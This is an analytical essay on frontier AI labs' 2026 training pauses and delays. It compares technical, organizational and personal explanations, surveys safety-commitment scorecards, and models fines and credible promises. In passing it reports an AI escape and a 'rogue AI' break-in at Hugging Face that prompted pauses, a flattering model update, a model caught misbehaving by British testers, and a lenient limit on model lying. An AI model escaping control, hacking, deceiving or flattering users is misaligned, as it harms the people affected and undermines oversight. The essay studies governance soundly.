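On November 30, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which explained what Anthropic had done since September and proposed a law to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it had postponed the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six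 Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

The delay did not affect models already on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. The reassignment may slow Anthropic more than the delay, because if those employees stay in their new jobs, the teams that make models more capable will still be without them when pretraining starts.

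Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If the company trained four such models in a year, the waits would total eight weeks. Researchers could presumably still use the previous model during that time, so they would lose less than eight weeks of progress.

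Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial by that measure, since a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Others thought the delay should be compared with the time that safety research needs. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He thought America's lead over China was far too short for that, so the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

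Amodei still regards a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended that position with a calculation. If AI has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with a less careful company in the lead, then Anthropic stopping alone would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%. The conclusion depends on those numbers and on the assumption that nobody would follow Anthropic's example, but it explains how a company worried about AI could accept a short delay and still refuse a long one.

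### Marketing, lobbying or sincere concern

Many people distrusted the calls for a slowdown. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Berkowitz also noted that Musk had a business interest in Anthropic, a major customer of his data centers. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

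Regulatory capture means shaping rules so that they protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. For example, Anthropic might be able to afford strict testing requirements that would ruin a small competitor. The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable, because the leading labs might well gain from such rules, and in September they faced a Congress eager to act. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

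Sacks's own test now partly favors the companies. Anthropic delayed its training before any law required it, and Amodei announced the delay four weeks after the midterm elections, too late to influence them. OpenAI had paused some training in August, before Sacks issued his challenge. These actions do not rule out self-interest, since a company can make a small sacrifice to win favorable rules. But Amodei opposed a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones. A company that only wanted uniform and predictable rules would have had good reason to support it.

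Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and might need its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Someone else replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause that the chief executive had described so publicly. That is plausible, but an insider might not see a routine gap between projects as a deception. Amodei says the run was originally due in November, so evidence of the old schedule would settle the question, and Anthropic's new outside evaluators may be able to check it.

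Others accepted that the leaders were sincere but thought their proposals too weak. Also on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI should surpass people, and a rule that companies must show they have adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). The technology writer Stephen Downes considered this a fancy way of saying that there were no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). He has a point about the evolving limits, because a limit that can always move may never stop anyone. The safeguards rule could be effective if someone outside the company decided whether the safeguards were adequate.

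Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and only sometimes made short-term sacrifices for its mission. This description seems fair, since Anthropic delayed one training run in the same month that it released a new flagship model.

### Evidence, listings and a change of mind

The technical lens explains why Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Pachocki changed their views at about the same time. They ran or advised competing organizations and had often disagreed, but they had seen the same incidents and the same acceleration. If one person's conviction had been decisive, the others would have had less reason to agree within hours. However, public and political pressure on all of them had also risen that week, and this may have contributed to the timing.

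The technical lens explains Anthropic's delay less completely. By Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong to prompt it, and the dangers he described had been known since the summer. But the position of Anthropic's main rival had changed. OpenAI had lost roughly six weeks of some training, two weeks in August and about a month in the autumn. RogerDearnaley noticed that this was about as long as Anthropic's delay. He also suspected that Anthropic was less worried about being overtaken by Chinese labs, because American companies had made their models harder to copy. Under the technical lens, such calculations make a six-week delay look acceptable in November when it might not have been in July, but Amodei did not give this as a reason.

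Through the organizational lens, the stock-market listing could explain the timing of the announcement. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and a company about to sell shares has an incentive to avoid unsettling investors. However, he wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" made the decision, so the dates are weak evidence. The wish to avoid disrupting customers better explains which work Anthropic stopped. It postponed the first stage of a future model, which nobody could yet buy, and left its current products alone.

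OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain through the organizational lens. The company paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to sell, then stopped its most capable training again a month later. An analyst who relied on deadlines and revenue would have expected OpenAI to keep training while it investigated the incidents. Someone who had read the Preparedness Framework would have made a better prediction in August, because the framework already contained the rule about critical capabilities.

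The personal lens is most useful for Anthropic. No incident, law or written rule forced the company to delay in November, and Amodei had been explaining publicly since September how he had changed his mind. Under another chief executive, the company might have responded to the same evidence only with more security work. But Amodei wrote that "we" decided, and hundreds of Anthropic employees had signed the letter about pacing in July. There is no way to tell whether he persuaded the company or allowed it to do what many of its staff already wanted.

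### How Karnofsky's forecast fared

A pause or slowdown would contradict Karnofsky's forecast only if a company acted unilaterally, the effect was significant and a policy was the cause.

| Pause or delay in training | Unilateral? | Significant? | Caused by a written policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Yes | Two weeks for some models, longer for the largest planned run | Partly, through the rule that applied to Astra |
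| OpenAI, September to October | Yes | About a month for its most capable models | Probably not; an escape caused it |
| Anthropic, November to January | Yes, but after OpenAI had lost similar time | At least six weeks before pretraining | No, a newly raised standard |

All three were unilateral in the ordinary sense, because no agreement or law obliged the companies to stop. The term fits Anthropic slightly less well, because the company could see that its closest rival had already slowed down.

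The two longer delays seem significant for the companies but too short to change the course of the technology. A month without frontier training is a serious setback for a company in a close race, and a prediction of it in February would probably have surprised most people in the industry. But a month is tiny compared with the years of extra research that Lifland wants. OpenAI still released a flagship model in November, and the pace of development at Anthropic remained far above the previous year's.

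Karnofsky's forecast was most accurate about policy, since the longest delays had other causes. OpenAI's August slowdown is the exception, because the company said its framework required it to slow down on Astra. Karnofsky was wrong about this case if the hold on Astra counts as significant, but narrowly right if only the two-week pause counts, since that pause was short and covered models that the rule did not clearly apply to. OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the framework, so the rule may change.

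The forecast was unlikely to be wrong about Anthropic. Karnofsky had led the work to remove the company's general duty to pause, so by November it no longer had a rule that could have forced the delay. Under the old policy, the poor security that Amodei wanted six weeks to improve might have triggered that duty.

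## How well each lens predicts across companies and cases

Between November 2023 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made fourteen decisions that can be used to compare the three lenses. A lens counts as silent if it gave no definite prediction. Each lens was silent on the timing and the decision-maker unless its cell mentions them.

| Decision | Technical | Organizational | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
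| OpenAI dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Silent | Wrong | Right, also on who |
| OpenAI reinstates Altman, November 2023 | Silent | Right | Wrong |
| OpenAI refuses chips to the Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Wrong | Right | Silent |
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o, May 2024 | Right | Right, also on when and who | Silent |
| OpenAI adopts a clause about rivals, April 2025 | Right | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI launches the flattering update, April 2025 | Wrong | Right | Silent |
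| OpenAI withdraws the update, April 2025 | Right | Silent | Silent |
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Right | Right | Silent |
| Anthropic drops most of its duty to pause, February 2026 | Right | Right, also on when | Silent |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Right | Right | Silent |
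| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Right | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | Right | Wrong | Silent |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Silent | Wrong | Right |
| **Right, wrong, silent** | **9, 2, 3** | **7, 4, 3** | **3, 1, 10** |

Some of these marks are debatable. The organizational lens makes no prediction about OpenAI's August pause because the company's routines conflicted. Its launch plans favored more training, but its safety framework required a halt if a model became too dangerous. The technical lens makes no prediction about Anthropic's delay because the dangers had been known since the summer and could have justified an earlier delay or none at all. On Anthropic's duty to pause, the organizational lens was only loosely right about timing, since it predicted just that a change would come before the next requirements applied.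 The table omits resignations because individuals made those decisions.

The technical lens predicted decisions correctly most often, which is surprising given how many insiders described deadlines, budgets and pressure. It failed twice, both times at OpenAI. The warning signs about the flattering update were vague (a few testers felt uneasy), and the Superalignment team was preparing for a distant danger from AI that did not yet exist. The companies responded more reliably to concrete dangers, such as a model that could break into computers.

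### Removing cases one at a time

Removing any single case would not change the ranking of the lenses by number of correct predictions. The technical lens leads the organizational lens by two, and no one case can reduce that lead by more than one. Leaving out both the withdrawal of the flattering update and OpenAI's September pause would tie the two lenses at seven.

Counting correct predictions penalizes a lens for cases where it makes no definite prediction. Among definite predictions, the technical lens was right 82% of the time (9 of 11), the personal lens 75% (3 of 4) and the organizational lens 64% (7 of 11). Excluding a single case can change this order. The personal lens would have a perfect record and rank first if Altman's return were excluded, but it would rank last if the restriction on Mythos Preview were excluded.

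The technical and organizational lenses made opposite predictions in only four cases, which are the most informative ones. The organizational lens was right about the Superalignment team's chips and the launch of the flattering update, and the technical lens was right about Mythos Preview and the September pause. Removing any one of these cases would break the tie. The technical lens leads overall because it was right in three cases where the organizational lens made no prediction, while the reverse happened once.

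### Promises to the White House

All fourteen decisions attracted attention, often because a company had departed from its usual practice. This selection is probably unfair to the organizational lens, which predicts usual practice. Studies that score many companies on the same list of promises provide a fairer sample.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. They used only information that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

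OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 37%, and Apple scored 13%. The average was about 53%.

Companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, only Anthropic for a program against insider threats, and no company for helping citizens understand AI. But all 16 had reported what their models could do, which also helps them promote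 the models.

Watermarking and similar labels for AI-made content had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies got full credit by default because they made no models that produce audio or images.

The scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero. The scores also can't show that signing changed anything, since a company might have done the same work anyway.

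The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. This fits the organizational lens, because the members probably had more staff and established routines for safety work. But the promises were also most relevant to the members, since several of the other companies mainly used models built by someone else and had few weights of their own to protect.

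### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Unlike the White House promises, this one had a deadline of February 10, 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that ten of the sixteen had failed to meet at least part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

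Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the original deadline. Six signatories, including the French company Mistral, had published none, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published documents on AI governance or safety that METR did not count.

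The organizational lens is little help in predicting a company's decisions when its safety framework is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. The criteria were deliberately ambitious, so the low scores are not very surprising. A bigger problem is that wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

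### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by June 3. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling very advanced AI, and none got more than a D+ in that area.

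The three assessments cover different companies, but they rank the best-known ones similarly:

| Company | White House promises, to December 2024 | Strength of framework, 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The organizational lens would predict a stable order if good safety practice depends on staff and routines that take years to build. But the assessments are not independent, because they draw on many of the same public documents. The order can also change quickly. Between the winter and summer editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

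The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. But within six months of the institute's June cutoff, OpenAI had paused training twice and Anthropic had delayed its next model, so the weaker pledges predicted these two companies' behavior poorly.

### Late and missing system cards

Companies decide whether to publish a system card every time they launch a model, so these decisions could eventually provide a much larger sample than dismissals or pauses.

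Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025 but did not publish a six-page model card until three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers called this a breach of trust and argued that Google had broken its promise in Seoul to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google said it was keeping its commitments.

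The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. A timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the lawmakers' letter, shows that Google first offered the model as "Experimental". Google published the card on the day it offered essentially the same model as a "Preview", so the card was on time if the Preview counts as the release. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. The card did not mention outside testing until April 28, when Google added a line about unnamed testers. A longer report followed in late June.

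Other companies also published little that year. As Nolan notes, Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*), even though it had promised in its framework to share test results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had run some tests for dangerous abilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. If he was right, xAI only needed to write up its results, so the cost of testing does not explain the missing card.

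The organizational lens predicts these four launches well, because in each case the company released the model and delayed, shortened or omitted the safety documentation. The technical lens can explain GPT-4.1, since a weaker model leaves less to report, but not Grok 4. The personal lens would have been misleading about xAI. Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so an analyst relying on his stated beliefs would have expected him to insist on a safety report.

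Since then xAI has published at least one card, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. It is dated April 7, but that doesn't show whether it came out with the model. Two months later the experts behind the safety index gave xAI a D for sharing information, Meta a D+ and Google DeepMind a B-. These grades cover much more than system cards, but they suggest that Google was disclosing considerably more than the other two.

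We can't tell from four bad launches how often companies fail, because model cards published on time rarely make the news. One late card in a year would be a good record for a company that launched 20 models, but a serious lapse for one that launched two. A proper count would include every launch and the number of days until its card appeared.

### What kept promises have in common

Whether a company keeps a promise is most strongly linked to how easy the promise is to keep. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments described their models' abilities, but only five got any credit for protecting model weights, which is expensive. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had already built and dropped later ones that might have forced it to stop. Some promises are easy to keep because they set a low standard. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points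 out that xAI's limit for dishonesty allows a model to lie in just under half of its answers on a test called MASK.

Both the technical and the organizational lens can explain why the resources a promise requires matter, since a promise that requires few is easy to justify and takes little from any department. Promises that require more are better for telling the two lenses apart. OpenAI's pledge of chips to the Superalignment team supports the organizational lens, because who would lose the chips mattered more than how valuable OpenAI said the work was.

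Companies also seem more likely to keep their promises when outsiders can see what they do. OpenAI withdrew its harsh exit terms within a week of their exposure, and Google disclosed more about Gemini after critics complained. This mostly supports the technical lens, because publicity makes breaking a promise more damaging to the company, although Altman's embarrassment over the exit terms may have been a personal motive too. The scorecards probably exaggerate the effect of visibility, since they don't count promises kept in private.

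The evidence on whether deadlines help is mixed. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories published a framework, though many were late. OpenAI's computing pledge to its Superalignment team had no yearly schedule, and the company never came close to meeting it. Deadlines support the organizational lens because they give staff a reason to do the work now. But a deadline tied to a "release" is weak if the company can decide what counts as a release.

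There is little evidence that naming an owner for a safety commitment predicts whether a company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in any detail, while eight of the twelve companies got no credit. Anthropic also had the highest overall score, but its score included credit for having such an officer. The company dropped most of its duty to pause despite having a Responsible Scaling Officer. If naming an owner did help, that would support the organizational lens if any competent person in the job kept the promise, and the personal lens if only some did.

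Legal force works best when the rule is specific. Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5 after a government order, at an obvious cost to its business. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request before launching the model publicly in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe, but thought the documents still had "weak teeth".

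A vague rule leaves room for argument even when it has legal force. Fortune (2026) reported that the watchdog The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex that February. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and The Midas Project said the company had not applied the protections against misbehavior that its own framework required. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company was activating the associated safeguards. OpenAI rejected the watchdog's reading of the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains that the same law did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

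A rule's legal force supports the technical lens if executives weigh the penalty each time, and the organizational lens if compliance staff apply the rule routinely. The public record seldom shows which happened.

### Different lenses for different questions

The cases support using the organizational lens for routine conduct better than they support using the personal lens for crises and timing. The organizational lens was right about the launches of GPT-4o, its flattering update and Fable 5, and it fits the neglected system cards. In OpenAI's board crisis, the personal lens was right about the dismissal but wrong about the return, and it never predicted a date. Karnofsky's arrival at Anthropic helps explain when the company changed its policy, but few outsiders could have used it to forecast the month.

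The cases suggest that the technical lens predicts best when a company has just found a concrete danger, and the organizational lens when it has not. The personal lens is most useful when neither new evidence nor a rule forces a choice and a powerful person has already said what they want, as Amodei had two months before Anthropic announced its delay.

This division is a hypothesis drawn from the cases it explains, so only new cases can test it. If labs often postponed launches for safety reasons after unremarkable test results, the organizational lens would be a bad guide to routine conduct. If another lab's model broke into a real company and the lab kept training as before, the technical lens would have failed on the kind of case it should predict best. If a lab replaced its chief executive and kept making the same choices when no rule or new evidence required them, the personal lens would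 lose most of its value.

The organizational lens can be tested within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hiring an auditor is fairly cheap, easy to check and tied to a date, so the lens predicts that most developers will comply on time. If several missed the deadline, that would cast doubt on the claim that low cost, visibility and fixed dates make compliance more likely.

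### Limits of the comparison

Fourteen cases from two companies is a very small sample, and some of the cases are related. Altman's dismissal and return belong to one crisis, and the Hugging Face break-in was part of the background to all three training pauses and delays. Guessing by coin toss would get seven or more of 11 predictions right about 27% of the time, so the organizational lens may have done no better than chance. The technical lens looks better, because guessing would get nine or more right only about 3% of the time. But that calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that nobody knew the outcomes when assigning the marks, and neither assumption holds.

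Hindsight affects both what each lens seems to have predicted and how its predictions are scored. The personal lens is credited with predicting Altman's dismissal only because of a document that became public later. Without that document, it would have two correct predictions and one wrong one. Later information similarly helped the organizational lens with the date of the GPT-4o launch.

The table also leaves out decisions not to act, which attract less attention. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, although British testers had just caught one of its models misbehaving. Counting this decision as right for the organizational lens and wrong for the technical lens would cut the technical lens's lead from two cases to one. That score would be uncertain, because a later report said Anthropic had paused some training too.

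Many of the sources had something to gain. Company accounts probably favor the technical lens, because a business would rather cite evidence than a sales target as the reason for a decision. Leaks from unhappy staff probably favor the organizational and personal lenses.

In four of the fourteen cases, the technical and organizational lenses both predicted the decision correctly. Those cases count as successes for both lenses, but they do not show which explanation was true.

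## Designing safety commitments that are kept

Frontier labs have mostly kept the promises that required little of them. It is harder to write a safety commitment that a company will keep when it could profit by breaking it.

### What makes a promise credible

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of credible promises in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People believe a promise if they can see that whoever made it will still want to keep it when the time comes, or will have no choice. Giving up options can therefore be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy will expect it to fight. Schelling noticed that companies even benefit from the right to be sued, because few people would lend to a borrower whom no court could force to repay.

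He also recommended splitting a large promise into small ones. Two people who distrust each other may be unable to trade $1 million at once, because whoever pays first could lose it all. If they trade $10,000 at a time, either can gain only $10,000 by cheating, and doing so ends a profitable deal. A lab does something similar when it promises specific protections for its next model instead of complete safety for a model several generations away.

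A lab cannot make a pause irreversible. After promising to pause, it still has its chips, staff and customers, and it could resume training at any time. It will keep the promise only if it wants to or if someone can heavily penalize the lab for breaking it.

### The price of breaking a promise

A company deterred only by penalties will comply if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

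Suppose a company could gain $100 million by releasing a model without a safeguard it had promised, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to be above $400 million to deter the company, because a quarter of $400 million only equals the gain.

The chance of detection has to include the chance of proof. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing the missing safeguard and a 50% chance of then proving that the company broke its commitment, the chance of both is 25%. Raising the chance of proof to 90% through clearer wording would lower the necessary penalty to about $222 million. If inspectors also raised the chance of noticing to 90%, about $123 million would be enough. Precise wording and inspections can therefore replace much of a fine that legislatures are unlikely to approve.

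Lost reputation is a penalty too, and it could be larger than any fine. A company worth $1 trillion loses $400 million in market value if its shares fall by 0.04%. But investors may welcome a broken safety promise if it brings a product to market sooner.

Amodei has more confidence in recruitment. He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Even if Amodei is right, this works best for practices that recruits can see from outside the company.

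### Fines in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide what goes in it. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the state lets companies design the safeguards because they know the technology best, and then checks their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress has not.

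SB 53 turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the fines for breaking it are low. They are capped at $1 million per violation, even when a company ignores its own framework (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. California's legislators had also started at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

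| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters, with a one-in-four chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $750,000 |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, later violations | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| EU AI Act, for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales | $600 million | $150 million |

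Under SB 53, a prosecutor would need more than 400 separate violations to deter the company in the example. Even SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have been too weak. It capped fines at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the first fine would have been at most $100 million, enough to deter a gain of $25 million.

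Only the European fine in the table is large enough. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and this power took effect in August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks they will accept and to report a model's risks to the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company can be fined for breaking the Act but not for departing from the code alone, so how much the code deters depends on how closely the Commission links following the code to complying with the Act.

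Fines also matter only for conduct that a law covers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, 2025, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*). Legislators also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law, which Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

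A law that enforces a company's own rules can discourage the company from writing clear ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. It promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: hacking, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained in September that OpenAI had not assigned any tiers to its major releases since May. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project could make this complaint only because OpenAI had promised something easy to check, and other companies' lawyers may conclude that vaguer promises are safer.

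OpenAI had tested these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a document separate from its RSP. A company's best-known promises may therefore not be the ones a state can enforce.

Lawsuits could add to the fines. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obey every AI law. That would preserve the right to be sued that Schelling valued. But courts award damages only after the harm, and a company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

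### Promises that depend on a rival

Competition creates a different problem, because a company may regret its promise when a rival makes none. Suppose companies A and B each decide every month whether to hold back or race. In each cell below, the first number is A's monthly benefit and the second is B's. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
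| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A promises to hold back whatever happens, B gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back, so B races. A then gets nothing but could get 2 by breaking its promise. A's unilateral promise therefore fails unless the penalty for breaking it is more than 2 a month.

Now suppose each company promises to hold back for as long as the other does. If both keep their word for six months, each gets 24. If B cheats and A finds out after a month, B gets 5 in the first month and 2 in each of the other five, or 15 in total, so B does better by keeping its promise, even without a fine. But if A took five months to find out, B would get 27 and would do better by cheating. The break-even point is four months, so a conditional promise works only if each company can check on the other fairly quickly.

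This argument also assumes that neither company knows when the race will end. If they knew which month was the last, each would gain by cheating that month because the other would have no time to respond. A company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has much the same incentive to cheat.

Karnofsky raises a more basic objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. In the table, a company in third place might get only 1 from mutual restraint, which would keep it in third place, and 2 from a race. No promise by A would persuade it to hold back. A conditional promise would let A race without breaking its word but would make nobody safer. The third-place company would need some other reason to slow down, such as a law that applied to everyone.

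The number of rivals also affects whether a conditional commitment applies. One of Anthropic's two duties to delay applies only if all competitors with similarly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of meeting this standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be only 59%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also contains a more modest promise. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything. This promise is easier to apply because Anthropic needs evidence about only one rival and one safeguard. Schelling recommended small steps of this sort.

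### Thresholds and a default for the grey zone

Under the technical lens, a company changes its plans when the evidence changes, so a good promise specifies that evidence in advance. Anthropic's current policy often calls for a "strong argument" that a risk is contained. The company admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, but it found lists of required controls too rigid. A lab could keep some flexibility by letting an outside tester update the test before each training run, as long as nobody could change it after seeing the results.

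A measurable threshold can still be too lenient, as xAI's limit on lying was, or leave some results unclassified. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, and a lab decides that a model is below the threshold if it completes five or fewer and above it if it completes 12 or more. The lab also needs a rule for a model that completes eight, or it will probably decide based on its launch schedule.

The best precedent is the 2025 rule under which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could follow this rule without delaying the launch because the protections were ready. If the default had been a long pause, staff would have been under pressure to find that the model was safe. A sensible rule for the model that completes eight tasks would therefore require the stronger protections immediately, another test within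 60 days, and a pause only if the second result was worse. The drawback is that customers of some harmless models would face unnecessary filters.

### Goals, owners, dates and reports

The organizational lens supports setting goals that staff can reach. Karnofsky compares goal-setting to a five-kilometer race, where an ordinary runner will go faster aiming for a personal record than for a world record. When Anthropic wrote its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it asked who would do the work and whether they thought it was possible. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews to motivate staff almost as well as the old threat of a pause did.

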